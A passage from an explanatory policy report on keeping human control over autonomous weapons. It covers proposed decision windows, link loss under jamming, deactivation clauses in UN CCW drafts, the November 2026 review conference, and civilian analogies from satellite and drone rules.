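The organisation that buys and uses these weapons may change sooner. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at an initial level by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the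 officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if it didn't pass legislation.

The new command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and it doesn't cover how people will stop them. The directive already applies to every combatant command, so the new command couldn't field an autonomous weapon without the usual review or a waiver. However, Special Operations Command is the only combatant command on the directive's list of organisations responsible for designing weapons and submitting them for review. If the new command gets its own power to buy weapons, the Pentagon should add it to that list.

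### Five seconds to decide

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress pass a law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defences that have to react faster would be exempt.

The five-second figure comes from research on how quickly people make sense of a situation. According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding, which keeps improving until about seven. ARI calls five seconds a conservative minimum. But one of the studies it cites is a laboratory test of drivers in automated cars, and judging whether a blurred shape is a tank could well take longer than checking the traffic. ARI also acknowledges that Patriot crews with less than ten seconds had little real chance to overrule the machine, which suggests that five is too few for difficult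 cases.

The proposal has no specific provision for link loss, so its effect would depend on what the weapon does when no operator responds. If the weapon attacks unless someone objects, jamming can block the objection, and the five-second decision window only delays the attack. If it needs approval, it can't attack new targets without a link. ARI describes semi-autonomous operation as the new baseline, which suggests that approval would be required. Commanders would then have the most reason to request waivers for heavily jammed missions, where a mistaken attack is hardest to stop.

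A weak link could also use up the whole window. Over the 50 kbit/s link that DARPA planned for its CODE drones, a 12.5-kilobyte picture takes two seconds to reach the operator. If the refusal has to return over the slow, jam-resistant channel described earlier, it takes four more seconds. The weapon would then fire one second before the refusal arrived, even if the operator decided instantly. Congress could fix this by having the window start when the picture reaches a person and by treating no answer as a refusal.

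The rule would do little to limit drones with terminal guidance, since a pilot who studied the target for five seconds before locking on would presumably satisfy it while the link still worked.

### Deactivation in the UN drafts

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) has been drafting possible rules. Under the group's December working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure either that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon "in a timely manner", or that the weapon has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both.

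The draft's "and/or" wording would allow a state to comply with only a radio off switch, which a jammer can block, or only a timer, which would leave no way to call the weapon off early if a ceasefire began. Requiring both would make up for the weakness of each. The draft also doesn't give a figure for "timely", whereas the mine protocol specifies 30 and 120 days.

The same draft would have states limit where and for how long an autonomous weapon operates, what types of target it attacks and how many times it attacks. These limits can work without a communications link. Another measure would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. That might rule out a drone that widens its target list after losing its link, although its owner could argue that people approved the change when they programmed it.

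By July 2026 the experts had a new draft with a paragraph on human control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists that paragraph's main elements, which include limits on operation and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to keep this detail.

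The ICRC also wanted to restore a rule from earlier drafts that would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank is still a military target hours later, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon. The ICRC's reasoning applies especially to a weapon that has lost its link, because operators cannot send it new information about the target.

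Some governments resisted requiring continuous human control. In one UN transcript, a delegation objected to a phrase that would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement for as long as a weapon operated. The delegation said this was impossible in practice because an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. In another transcript, Turkey said the text shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct control.

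The air-defence example shows that people can't judge every shot, but they may still be able to shut the system down between attacks, as the Patriot's operators could in 2003. A rule requiring operators to be able to act would be harder to meet with a drone beyond radio range. Its operators can't act once the link fails, so the drone would break the rule even if it was working perfectly. Governments would have to forbid such flights or accept an automatic limit as a substitute for operator control.

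Legal responsibility is another reason to keep some way of stopping a weapon. Jensen and Sharp argue in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* that commanders can't be held responsible for an errant weapon if they can't turn it off. They would also hold people responsible for stopping a weapon without good reason, but fear of punishment could make operators hesitate when a weapon needs to be stopped.

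### The November 2026 review conference

On 5 September nearly 130 countries agreed on a version of the experts' text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that this version understated the progress made but was a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty. Løvold calls it heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), so the measure on deactivation may be weaker than in the July draft.

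The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the text. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law already covered these weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

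According to Løvold, the mandate was narrowed during the last night. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to that verb and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., the verb was "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The decision does not settle how people should intervene or deactivate a weapon. Even if the experts keep the strongest wording from the earlier drafts, a government that objects to that wording can block it again in 2028.

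### Two civilian rules

Civilian regulators have dealt with lost contact in two quite different ways. The Radio Regulations, a treaty that the International Telecommunication Union administers, require satellites to carry devices that can end their transmissions immediately on command from the ground. The requirement is clear and easy to check before launch, but it did not help with Galaxy 15, which had stopped obeying commands.

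US aviation rules for small drones, known as Part 107, require the pilot to check before take-off that the control link works. The pilot must also make sure that the drone will pose no undue hazard to people, property or other aircraft if control is lost for any reason, including jamming. The rules leave the choice of fallback behaviour to the pilot.

The satellite rule would be easy to adapt to weapons as a requirement for a working off switch, but it would have the same weakness under jamming. The aviation rule would be more useful because it applies after the link is lost, but it is harder to adapt. Weapons are meant to be hazardous, so a military version would have to specify which people and objects a weapon must not endanger, and how long it may keep attacking without contact.
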